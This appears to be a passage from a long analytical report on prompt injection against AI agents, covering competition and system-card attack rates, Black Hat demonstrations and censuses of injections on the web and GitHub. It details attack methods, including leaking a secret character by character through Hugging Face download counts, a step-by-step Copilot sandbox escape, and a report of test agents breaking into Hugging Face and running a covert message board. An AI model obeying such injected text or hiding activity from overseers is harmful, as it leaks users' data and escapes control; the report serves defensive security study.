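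With enough tries, the overall success rate therefore approaches the share of scenarios that have a weakness the attacker can find. If tries were independent, the single-try rate of 17.8 per cent for Opus 4.6 operating a computer would make success within 200 tries practically certain. VentureBeat reports a measured rate of 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use test. If this test also had 14 scenarios, three of them withstood 200 tries each without safeguards.

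An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later tries have a better chance than the first, so the formula is not a safe upper limit. It also does not suit a mass mailing, such as the earlier example of one email to 10,000 assistants. The estimate of twenty hijackings there needs only the average single-try success rate and holds whether or not the tries are independent.

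### Two public competitions

Automated attackers find only the vulnerabilities their designers equipped them to find. Gray Swan's researchers have also run competitions in which members of the public attack agents.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger test, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3.3 per cent, succeeded. The violations included opening data without authorisation and making illicit financial transactions. The researchers then turned the most effective attacks into a benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more robust, and neither were models that used more computation on each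 answer.

Dziemian and colleagues reported a second competition in March 2026. It had 464 participants, a prize pool of $40,000 and 13 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call specialised tools, coding agents and agents that operate a computer. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, because the website gave each model a random name.

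In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply concealed the attack from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the concealment. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. That total includes every message a participant tried out. Participants formally submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded. The published rates for individual models use the larger total and leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

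Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, with little sign that participants were running out of ideas.

| Type of agent | Successful attempts (per cent) |
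|---|---|
| Calls specialised tools | 4.82 |
| Operates a computer | 3.13 |
| Writes code | 2.51 |

Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents did better because the test conversations, taken from real coding sessions, resembled material from the models' safety training. If so, attacks might succeed more often in unfamiliar coding work.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker with limited time might therefore do best to develop attacks on the most robust model available. One family of nearly identical attacks, in which the agent was told that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on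 nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues caution that their attackers knew more than real ones usually would. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, including the arguments of the tool call. The researchers therefore regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks on a single turn of conversation and advise against treating them as the rate of attacks in real use.

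Other features of the design lower the rates, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, almost twice its official rate, but in nearly half of these cases its reply failed the second check, for example by revealing the attack. An assistant that has emailed the discount sheet to a stranger has still leaked it, even if its reply says so. Participants also had only one turn, so they could not read the agent's reply and follow up in the same conversation.

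### What developers report

When AI developers release a major model, they publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. In July 2026 Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor in three settings. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Tries per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
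|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03 (23 of 40) | 0.56 (13 of 40) | 0.18 (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14 (7 of 14) | 0.54 (1 of 14) | 0.25 (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5 (81 of 129) | 3.70 (11 of 129) | 0 (0 of 129) |

These are large improvements, and most of them come from the model itself. The rows are not comparable because the attackers differed. Professional testers supplied the attacks in the browser test, and Anthropic selected scenarios where the agent was certain to see the malicious text.

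The zero figure applies to "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. One program checks tool results for injected instructions and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic's office product, Claude Cowork, always runs at least the first check. The 3.7 per cent figure therefore overstates the risk to Cowork users, and the zero may understate it for people who leave auto mode off.

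A result of zero also does not prove that the true rate is zero. When nothing happens in *n* independent trials, statisticians commonly take about 3/*n* as the highest plausible rate. For 1,290 attempts, that is 0.23 per cent. But the ten attempts in each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios instead, which gives 2.3 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

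Progress has been uneven between models. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. But in the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time, almost as often as on Opus 4.8. The rate for Sonnet 5, a less capable model, was 0.93 per cent. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against either model. The benchmark score greatly understated the risk of running Mythos 5 as a browser agent without safeguards.

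Comparisons between companies are harder. On Gray Swan's current benchmark, attackers succeeded within fifteen tries in 2.0 per cent of cases against Anthropic's Opus 5 and, according to The Decoder, in 2.8 per cent against Claude Fable 5. The most robust model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5 per cent. Anthropic also lists three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with Sol at 20.0 per cent, Terra at 30.4 and Luna at 43.9. It says the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because the attacks came from a competition in which participants had targeted that model.

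OpenAI's tests put its three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, a model trained to find weaknesses in its other models. The three models differ much less in OpenAI's tests than in Gray Swan's, so Luna may resist GPT-Red's attacks well but do poorly against those that people wrote for the competition. GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05 per cent of the time, but that figure greatly understates the risk when Sol reads a stranger's email, because an attack in an email is indirect.

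The companies also differ in how much they publish. In February, Anthropic broke down its attack success rates for Opus 4.6 by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguards, and VentureBeat then described it in a headline as the only developer that published numbers. OpenAI has narrowed that gap with its figures for GPT-5.6, but readers can't directly compare the two companies' percentages because each company uses its own scenarios and attackers.

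All of these models now have successors or newer rivals, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's November card, which again has a section on prompt injection. The rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a poor guide to the newer models, because more capable models are not always harder to hijack. Mythos 5 was more capable than Sonnet 5 but far easier to hijack in the browser.

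### Reasons to doubt low rates

Developers do most of this testing themselves. They choose the scenarios, the attackers and the number of tries, and they have an interest in a low attack success rate. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Opus 5 in-house, although Gray Swan built the benchmark and the automated attacker for coding and computer use. In earlier cards, Anthropic also reported results from a live bug bounty in which outsiders attacked its newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when the card came out.

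Anthropic's comparison of Claude with rival models looks less biased than one might expect, because it tested Claude without additional safeguards and its competitors through their public services, which may have included some. Any resulting unfairness would have favoured the competitors. Competitions are a better check because participants want their attacks to succeed, but developers helped design the scenarios, and several of their employees are co-authors of the March 2026 paper. Gray Swan also gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models. This should help developers train more robust models, but it could also make later tests with similar attacks too easy.

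Fixed tests become less useful as they age. Anthropic stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark within a year of its publication because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A model can reach the maximum by becoming hard to hijack or by learning to recognise those particular attacks, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

Published defences have had the same problem. In *The attacker moves second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues broke defences whose inventors had reported attack success rates at or near zero, using attacks adapted to each defence. This was possible because, as the title suggests, the inventor has to settle on a defence before the attacker settles on an attack. Dziemian and colleagues cite this result as a reason to hold new competitions with new scenarios. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation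 (CAISI), which helped analyse their data, also argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets.

Defenders need a steady supply of new attacks to keep pace, but even a large supply may lack variety. A November 2026 study by He and colleagues examined this problem with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both are language models that learn to write injections by trial and error, with a reward for each one that works. The researchers ran each tool against the same small model on 560 practice tasks, then trained a separate copy of the model to resist every attack that had worked. They tested the two hardened copies against three attack methods not used in training either one.

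The model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, even though PISmith had succeeded in more of the practice tasks (68.75 per cent, compared with 33.39 per cent) and produced more working attacks (7,132, compared with 4,282). The best of the three new attacks hijacked the PISmith-trained model in 19 of 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained model in 11 of 40.

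The likely reason is that a tool that has found one trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, keeps collecting rewards by repeating it. Both tools have a mechanism meant to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy it by rephrasing a sentence or, as Zorz notes of RL-Hammer, by changing capital letters. The model then trains against thousands of versions of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others.

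A difference of eight tasks out of 40 could partly be chance, and the model was far smaller than the ones companies sell. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. When they rewarded the tool more for a new technique than for a new wording, the resulting models resisted attacks better.

Attacks also repeat in competitions among people. The successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected included five families of near-copies that worked across several scenarios. In four of these families, a single participant wrote every attack. A developer that advertises that its agent withstood thousands of attacks should therefore also state how many different techniques those attacks used.

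## What security conferences have demonstrated

Much of the public knowledge about weaknesses in commercial AI agents comes from Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences held in Las Vegas in the same week every August. Speakers demonstrate attacks on products already in use, often after giving the vendor some months to fix the flaws.

### How these conferences differ from academic ones

Black Hat is the more commercial of the two. A 2026 pass costs $2,495 to $3,399, compared with $520 to $600 for DEF CON, according to *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), a comparison by Semgrep, which sells code scanners. Reviewers choose talks from submitted proposals, usually well before the slides are ready. Black Hat describes its main talks, the Briefings, as peer-reviewed. It announced more than 100 of them for 2026, alongside more than 120 sponsored sessions.

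USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) are academic conferences, where referees read a complete paper, including its methods and results, before accepting it. Spracklen and colleagues presented their study of invented package names at USENIX Security, and readers of the paper can see how they arrived at their rates. Review takes time, so newer models may have replaced the ones a study tested by the time it appears.

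A conference talk usually proves that a flaw exists, which takes only one working attack. A vendor's patch makes the result hard to dispute. To estimate how common a flaw is, researchers need a sample they did not pick for its flaws, as in the earlier study of authentication on live MCP servers.

### Black Hat USA 2025

In August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on six products. Zenity sells protection for AI agents. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the accompanying post, lists what the attacker needed in each case and how the vendor responded.

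| Product | What the attacker needed | What the attacker reached | Outcome by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connected to Google Drive | The victim's email address | Files in the victim's Drive, and ChatGPT's stored memory | Fixed; $1,111 reward |
| Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio | An agent that takes messages from the internet | All the agent's data, including a customer database | Fixed; $8,000 reward |
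| Cursor connected to Jira, a task tracker | A company mailbox that turns email into Jira tickets | Keys on the developer's computer | Report closed; Cursor called it a known issue |
| Salesforce Einstein | A public web form that opens customer cases | Customers' contact addresses, which the attacker could replace | Report closed; Salesforce said a fix was under way |
| Google Gemini | An email or calendar invitation | The answers Gemini gave, such as a supplier's bank details | Report closed |
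| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email or calendar invitation | The answers Copilot gave, such as a phishing link | Report closed |

The attacks on Cursor and Salesforce worked through systems that turn outsiders' messages into internal records. Anyone can write to a company's support mailbox, but the resulting ticket looks like the company's own. A developer who asks Cursor about open tickets may not realise that an outsider wrote one of them.

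In the table, "fixed" means only that the injection the researchers had used no longer worked. A different wording might still work. The speakers had already shown the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot at Black Hat in 2024, and the attacks still worked a year later.

Zenity (2025) advertised AgentFlayer to the press as a set of zero-click attacks, but the speakers classed the attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as one-click in their own post, because they do harm only if the user acts on the false answer. Zenity also told the press that several vendors had declined to fix the flaws because they considered the behaviour intended. That does not describe Salesforce, which had told the researchers that its engineers were working on the problem but gave no date.

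*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), presented at Black Hat that summer, documents 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker sends the victim an email or a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, the title enters Gemini's context. In tests on the researchers' own accounts, the instructions made Gemini delete appointments, leak emails, stream video of the user through Zoom, and open the windows of a flat with connected appliances.

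The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google said that before publication it had deployed confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better classifiers for spotting injections. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

Nassi and colleagues judged that 73 per cent of the threats they analysed posed a high to critical risk to users. They combined each threat's impact with its "likelihood", but their likelihood score measures only how easy an attack is. It averages six ratings from 0 to 3 for factors such as equipment, expertise and preparation time. An attack scores 2.67, or "very likely", if a layperson who knows only the victim's email address can prepare it on a laptop within a day and launch it at any time, and an everyday question to Gemini sets it off. It gets that score even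 if nobody has ever tried it. The 73 per cent figure therefore does not measure how many users will face an attack. After Google's changes, the researchers rated the remaining risk very low to medium.

### AI's share of the 2026 programme

A week before Black Hat USA 2026, Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, counted 35 of the 121 Briefings, or 29 per cent, as relevant to AI security. Black Hat gives the total only as "over 100", which is consistent with 121 but does not confirm it. The 35 also cover more than the security of agents. Of the talks Rousseau lists, ten are mainly about attacking or securing agents from an attacker's point of view, while nine are about using AI to find or exploit flaws in other things, such as the Chrome browser. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Zenity's talk on browser agents.

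Semgrep classified 2,295 talks from 2025 and 2026 at Black Hat, DEF CON and BSidesLV, a smaller event in the same week. The share that discussed AI rose by ten percentage points. The number of talks that combined AI with attack rose from 23 to 47, while the number that combined it with defence fell from 19 to 17. Most AI talks evidently fit neither group, because 105 talks at DEF CON 2025 alone (11 per cent of that event's talks) had AI as a main theme.

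In *Postcards From Las Vegas*, Plaskett (2026) described both the talks and the exhibition hall at Black Hat as heavily skewed towards AI and agents. According to the market research company Forrester (2026), the most discussed session concerned an accident rather than a hijacking. OpenAI explained how its models had come to break into Hugging Face during internal tests. The agents had turned a store of software packages into a shared message board, and they rebuilt it within days of OpenAI deleting the messages. None of this set off an alert.

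### Novee on the official build-system agents

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each offer an agent that software projects can add to their build systems on GitHub. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked all three agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), they ran in the companies' own GitHub repositories. Meged chose the companies that make the agents so that nobody could blame the flaws on an inexperienced customer. The attacker needed only a GitHub account from which to file a bug report.

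Anthropic's agent could run a few version-control commands without approval if they passed 23 checks for smuggled commands. Meged found an option in the manual for one of these commands that names another program to run. The option contains no suspicious characters, so it passed the checks. An attacker could use it to run a program that sends out every secret available to the job.

Anthropic responded by removing most of the commands. But Claude Code, the underlying program, still approved more than 40 read-only commands automatically and restricted only those on a shorter list to the project folder. That list included the usual command for displaying a file but not one that displays the same file backwards. The hijacked agent could therefore read the job's secrets, and an optional reporting feature published them in the job's summary. Anthropic at first replied that its threat model did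 not cover such file reading, but later closed the reporting channel.

The agent could now read a secret but had no obvious way to send it anywhere. It could fetch pages from about 98 approved websites without asking. One of these was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see how often it has been downloaded. Meged published 64 models, one for each possible character in the secret. When the hijacked agent requested the model for the first character, that model's download count rose, which revealed the character to Meged. By repeating this for each position, Meged could recover the whole secret. The list of approved websites did not prevent the leak, even though none of those sites would have accepted an upload of the secret.

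Google's agent approved all its own tool calls because nobody was present to approve them. The software removed secrets from the agent's process but left them in the process that had started it, where the agent could still read them. It also checked the list of permitted commands at startup but did not enforce it when the agent ran a command. A stranger could therefore have gained write access to the Gemini CLI project by filing one bug report. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale, and changed what the program trusts when it runs unattended.

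OpenAI had divided the work between two agents. One read the bug report and classified it, and the other held a GitHub token and applied the label. Ordinary code checked the classification before the second agent acted on it. But both agents worked in the same folder, so a hijacked first agent could leave a file of standing instructions there, which the second would load as if its owner had written them. OpenAI moved the agents into separate jobs with separate copies of the project and made the sandbox read-only.

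All three companies fixed the vulnerabilities Meged reported, though Anthropic needed three patches over about three months. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* (2026) lists the vulnerable releases as Claude Code before 2.1.163, Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 and Google's build-system agent before 0.1.22.

### Frameworks and browsers

Many companies build their own agents from a framework instead of buying a finished product. Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of Check Point, another security company, examined four widely used frameworks: LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. Rousseau's preview of their talk describes exploitable flaws in the code that many frameworks use to store memories, plan steps and save or reload data. An attacker would need to get text into the agent's context, but the attack would not require the agent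 to have any tools. The text could take effect several turns later or spread to other agents.

If that is right, removing risky tools from an agent protects less than owners expect, because the framework itself acts on what the model writes. But the preview is weak evidence of how serious the flaws are, because it appeared before the talk and gives no success rates, affected versions or fixes.

Zenity returned to Black Hat in 2026 with PleaseFix, a group of attacks on browser agents. For three decades, browsers have followed the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading data that belongs to another. A browser agent can get around this rule without breaking it, since it reads a page on one site and then acts on another where the user is logged in. The attacker hides instructions in ordinary content and waits for an agent to come across them while working on the user's request.

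According to Zenity (2026), the attacks succeeded without a click from the user against every major browser agent the company tested, including Claude in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Depending on the product, the attacker could steal data, take over accounts or control the victim's computer. Some vendors patched quickly and others regarded the behaviour as intended, but Zenity does not specify in its summary which vendors responded in which way. According to Rousseau, Artem Chaikin of Brave, which makes its own browser, argued in a talk that the usual web security mechanisms cannot deal with the weaknesses that browser agents introduce.

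### Rubrik on Copilot's sandbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot can write short programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, and run them in a sandbox (an isolated environment without internet access). Lahav (2026) describes in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* how a researcher at Rubrik Zero Labs escaped this sandbox.

1. The victim receives a Word document that looks like routine business, uploads it to Copilot and asks for help in filling it in. A white rectangle covers the instructions meant for the model.
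2. Copilot follows them and runs the attacker's program, which poses as a performance test. Copilot refuses such code when it can see what the code does.
3. The program takes full control of the sandbox. This is possible because a script that runs with administrator rights is open to editing by ordinary users.
4. From the sandbox, the program contacts a service on the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs. The service asks for no password and can write files almost anywhere on the host, so the attacker can use it to run commands there.
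5. The host does have internet access, and it connects to the attacker's server.
6. The document has also told Copilot to treat the program's output as instructions. The attacker can now type a request, read Copilot's answer and type another.

An attacker using EchoLeak had to decide in advance what to ask for, whereas one using ChatMate can look through the victim's mail, files and chats and base each request on the last answer until the conversation reaches its maximum length. Lahav also tried and failed to reach other customers' data from the host.

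Microsoft learned of the flaws on 10 February 2026, fixed the one inside the sandbox in March and the escape to the host in mid-April, and paid a reward of $48,000. Because of these fixes, the chain no longer worked against Copilot by the time of the talk in August, and Lahav had to simulate the connection to the attacker's server in the recorded demonstration. The service on the host was part of Microsoft's cloud platform, so its flaw had also affected customers who ran ordinary programs there.

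### NVIDIA's AgentBreaker

Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen of NVIDIA asked how cheaply a program could find flaws like these. Their program, AgentBreaker, first asks an agent to list its tools, and agents often give the full list. It then plans and tries an attack on each tool, revising any attack that fails. AgentBreaker runs on an open model with 30 billion parameters, which they trained for less than an hour on about 5,000 examples of attacks against imitation agents.

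In tests on 30 agents, AgentBreaker exploited 66.1 per cent of the vulnerable tools, up from 52.4 per cent for its open model before training. In the same role, Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 68.2 per cent, GPT-5.2 63.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.4 per cent. With only 30 agents, the two-point gap between AgentBreaker and Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance. A scan costs about 69 cents with a leading commercial model and less than one cent with an open model of this size, which also doesn't refuse the task.

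These percentages count only tools that were vulnerable to begin with, so they do not mean that two-thirds of agents have an exploitable flaw. The test targets were not a sample of deployed products, and there was no vendor to issue a fix. But a thorough attempt costs less than a cent, so an attacker can afford to try agents that are not worth a skilled person's time. Successors to the commercial models in the comparison have since come out, and they may be better at finding flaws or more likely to refuse.

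### From demonstrations to prevalence

Some of the speakers looked for possible targets, though none of these talks shows how many installations are open to attack. The AgentFlayer team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, along with hundreds of mailboxes that create Jira tickets and hundreds of web forms that create Salesforce cases. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that over 12,000 public workflows use Anthropic's build-system agent and over 1,000 use Google's.

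Such counts are a starting point for estimating exposure. A stranger can't trigger a workflow that runs only when a trusted colleague requests it, and an attacker has little to steal from one that holds no valuable credentials. The count of public workflows also omits private projects. Somebody would have to inspect the settings of a random sample to estimate how many of the 12,000 users are exposed.

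Speakers also choose to present attacks that worked. A researcher who tests ten products and hijacks three will give a talk about those three, and a proposal about the seven failed attempts would probably be rejected. Financial interests add to this bias. Semgrep remarks that some vendors show how to break things and then sell the fix. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding the week of its PleaseFix talk, and both Zenity and Semgrep were official Black Hat partners.

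Some speakers had a commercial motive, which is more reason to doubt their claims about scale than to doubt that the flaws are real. Microsoft is unlikely to have paid $48,000 for a flaw that didn't exist, and Google gave one in its own product the maximum severity score. Other speakers had no defence to sell. According to Rousseau, engineers from the games company Roblox described the sandboxes they built after a hidden instruction in a GitHub bug report led Claude Code to upload company credentials to a public repository.

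The best evidence against selective reporting is that the flaws recurred in nearly every product these researchers examined. Novee's three out of three is weak evidence alone. If half of all such agents were sound, a researcher who picked three at random would still find all of them flawed one time in eight. But Zenity reported successful attacks on six office and coding products in 2025 and on every major browser agent it tested in 2026, and Microsoft 365 Copilot has failed repeatedly, to EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ChatMate among others. Most of the few leading vendors appear on these lists, so a large group of unmentioned secure products is unlikely.

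Any leading agent has therefore probably had at least one serious flaw. The number of customers exposed depends partly on where the software runs. Microsoft could repair Copilot for everyone at once on its own servers, but a project that pinned an old version of Claude Code or Gemini CLI in its build system stays vulnerable until somebody updates it.

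## Attacks found outside the laboratory

Researchers have searched websites and GitHub for text written to manipulate AI, because laboratory tests and conference talks don't show how often people attack agents in practice. Two large censuses from 2026 found thousands of examples, but very few were meant to steal anything. Both counted only attempts, because a search of public pages can't show whether an agent followed the instructions.

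### How the two censuses worked

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The study compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and found 27,860 matches. After sorting and checking these, it confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000.

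The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They searched only for pages with suspicious phrases, so the results don't measure how common injections are. They used the results to describe what injections look like and what attackers use them for.

Nakibly and Babo found the fake maintenance notice to the gemini-cli agent in their GitHub census. They collected all 95 million public bug reports and proposed code changes from June to September 2026. They took about 48 million more items, including comments and older reports, from an incomplete public archive. They searched for hidden HTML comments rather than phrases, and found them in 4.9 million items.

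Two language models then picked out the comments that seemed to address an AI, which left 13,141 items. In 60 per cent of these, all the hidden text came from the project's own form, which GitHub copies into each new report, so the person who filed the report had not written it. Reviewers read each of the remaining 5,251 items. They confirmed 2,281 as hidden text for AI systems, and 43 of those as attacks.

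The models labelled 1,019 of the items as attacks, but human reviewers agreed on only 32 of those. The reviewers also identified 11 real attacks that the models had put in a milder category.

### Why keyword search misleads

Nakibly and Babo also searched one month of GitHub activity for prompt injection, using 3,721 phrases. After they set aside text by project owners and review tools, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to block attacks.

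Keyword searches also miss attacks in unfamiliar wording. The owner of a small project, a game bot for the chat service Discord, has a coding agent build the features that players request. One player asked for a new command and added, in hidden text, that it should also award the player a million points and that this part should stay secret during review. The request reads like any other feature request and contains no order to ignore anything. An agent that treats users' requests as specifications might build it.

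The web census had fewer false alarms, with 43 per cent of its matches in Common Crawl being real, but the search phrases still shaped the results. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the injections were direct instructions to the model to abandon its task, but a search built around phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would find mostly that kind. They describe their count as a lower bound because the search could miss disguised wording, other languages and text inside images. It also could not detect a site that shows a harmless page to an archive's crawler and a malicious one to an AI agent.

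The GitHub census covers only hidden text, so it leaves out attacks written in visible text, such as the bug-report title that probably let a thief into Cline's build system.

### Most of the text is not an attack

Of the injections found in Common Crawl, site operators had placed 80.6 per cent on their own sites. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that others had supplied for publication, such as job advertisements, and 1.8 per cent were in comments and similar posts by users.

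Many operators were trying to keep their pages away from scrapers, programs that copy web content in bulk. Of the 15,387 injections from all sources, about 4,100 told AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text. About 3,100 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. (An injection can have more than one purpose, so these groups overlap.)

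The largest group, about 8,500 injections, was meant to make the model produce useless output, most often by asking for random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class these as offensive, as the owner of a scraper probably would, but they are of little use for stealing data. Only 13 injections were meant to extract information, and nine of those targeted only the model's standing instructions. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database table.

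Text written by a website's own operator can still be dangerous, because some operators are criminals. Mascellino (July 2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

On GitHub, two-thirds of the hidden messages came from projects that were coordinating their own agents. In one project, an agent claims a bug report by posting a hidden message with the time, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. If several agents have posted claims, the one that posted first takes the report. Another 374 messages steered what an AI wrote, and 345 restricted outside agents or asked them to identify themselves. Forty-three messages asked for code reviews in Japanese, and attacks of all kinds also totalled 43.

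| Aim of the 43 GitHub attacks | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's credentials | 19 | A false update to a labelling agent's instructions, with a command that contacts an outside server |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | A bug report that requires any agent working on it to promote the author's other projects |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | A false note that a report has already passed review |

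One account posted 11 of the 16 side-job attacks on a single day, all in its own projects. Some of the other attackers may have been security researchers. The typical attacker's account was almost three years old, and six attacks sent data to services that researchers favour for proving that a command ran. Nakibly and Babo still counted those six, because such a service can receive a real secret and the victim cannot tell a researcher's test from a theft.

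The harmless messages could become a weakness. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, and an agent that doesn't check who wrote it might accept it. The researchers did not see an attacker copy a marker that a project used.

### Whether the attacks would have worked

Both teams replayed the injections they had found. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page given in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Across all 13 models, the injection was followed 3.9 per cent of the time when the page was plain text and between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent of the time in formats that preserved the page's structure. The smaller models followed it 8 per cent of the time in plain text.

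A likely reason is that the structure shows that a passage was hidden, whereas in plain text the instruction looks like part of the article. But some of the rates are low partly because the input was too long for the model, which then produced nothing. This happened in about a fifth of the runs with the page's HTML code and a quarter of those with the server's complete response. The test also gave the models no tools. An attack counted as successful when a model answered in German because the page told it to, which doesn't show that an agent would have sent a file to a stranger.

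The GitHub replay came closer to real use. Nakibly and Babo gave five models the role of the agent under attack, with imitation tools that recorded each call without running it. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out all or part of 8 of the 43 attacks (19 per cent). Seven of those eight attacks were aimed at agents that sort bug reports. Projects have good reason to use a small, cheap model for that job because the agent runs on every new report.

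The other four models, GPT-5.6 Terra and three versions of Claude 5.5, obeyed none of the 43 attacks. But each model was tested on each attack only once, and a real attacker can try again. By the rule of thumb for zero results, a model with this result could still obey up to about 7 per cent of such attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 also returned no answer in 22 cases, which stopped the attacks but left the bug reports unsorted.

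When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model carried out an attack. This result was inevitable because every attack in the sample was in an HTML comment. Removing comments would not stop an attack written in the visible part of the report.

### What one attack in 3.3 million items means

Dividing 142.7 million items by 43 attacks gives one attack in about 3.3 million items. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 random GitHub items a day:

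3,300,000 ÷ 10,000 = 330 days

Such an agent would therefore encounter an attack about every 330 days on average, and about a third of such agents would encounter none in a year. If the agent ran on a model that followed the instructions in 19 per cent of attacks, it would do so about once every five years.

This average is misleading because agents don't read items at random and attackers don't choose their victims at random. Of the 43 attacks, 24 were aimed at an agent that the project ran. Nineteen targeted projects of six organisations: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and the software company Elastic. In nine cases the attacker had studied the project closely enough to name the agent's real tools or output fields.

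A project that attackers single out can have a far higher rate of attacks than average. The census found four attacks on the gemini-cli project between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's bug reports and proposed changes in a single sequence, and the fourth attack was number 28901. Even counting every item since the project began, at least one in about 7,200 was an attack, more than 450 times the average rate.

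For most projects, which are small and have not been singled out by attackers, the average probably overstates the risk. The 43 attacks hit 32 projects, and a search of description files in 250,000 newly created projects found no attacks. The average is almost no help in estimating the risk to an office assistant, because researchers cannot survey its owner's mailbox.

### Signs of growth

On GitHub, the rate of hidden text addressed to AI rose from 7.0 per million new items in June 2026 to 15.4 in September. Most of the increase came from projects' messages to their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 11 of them from one account, followed by 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. These numbers are too small to show a trend.

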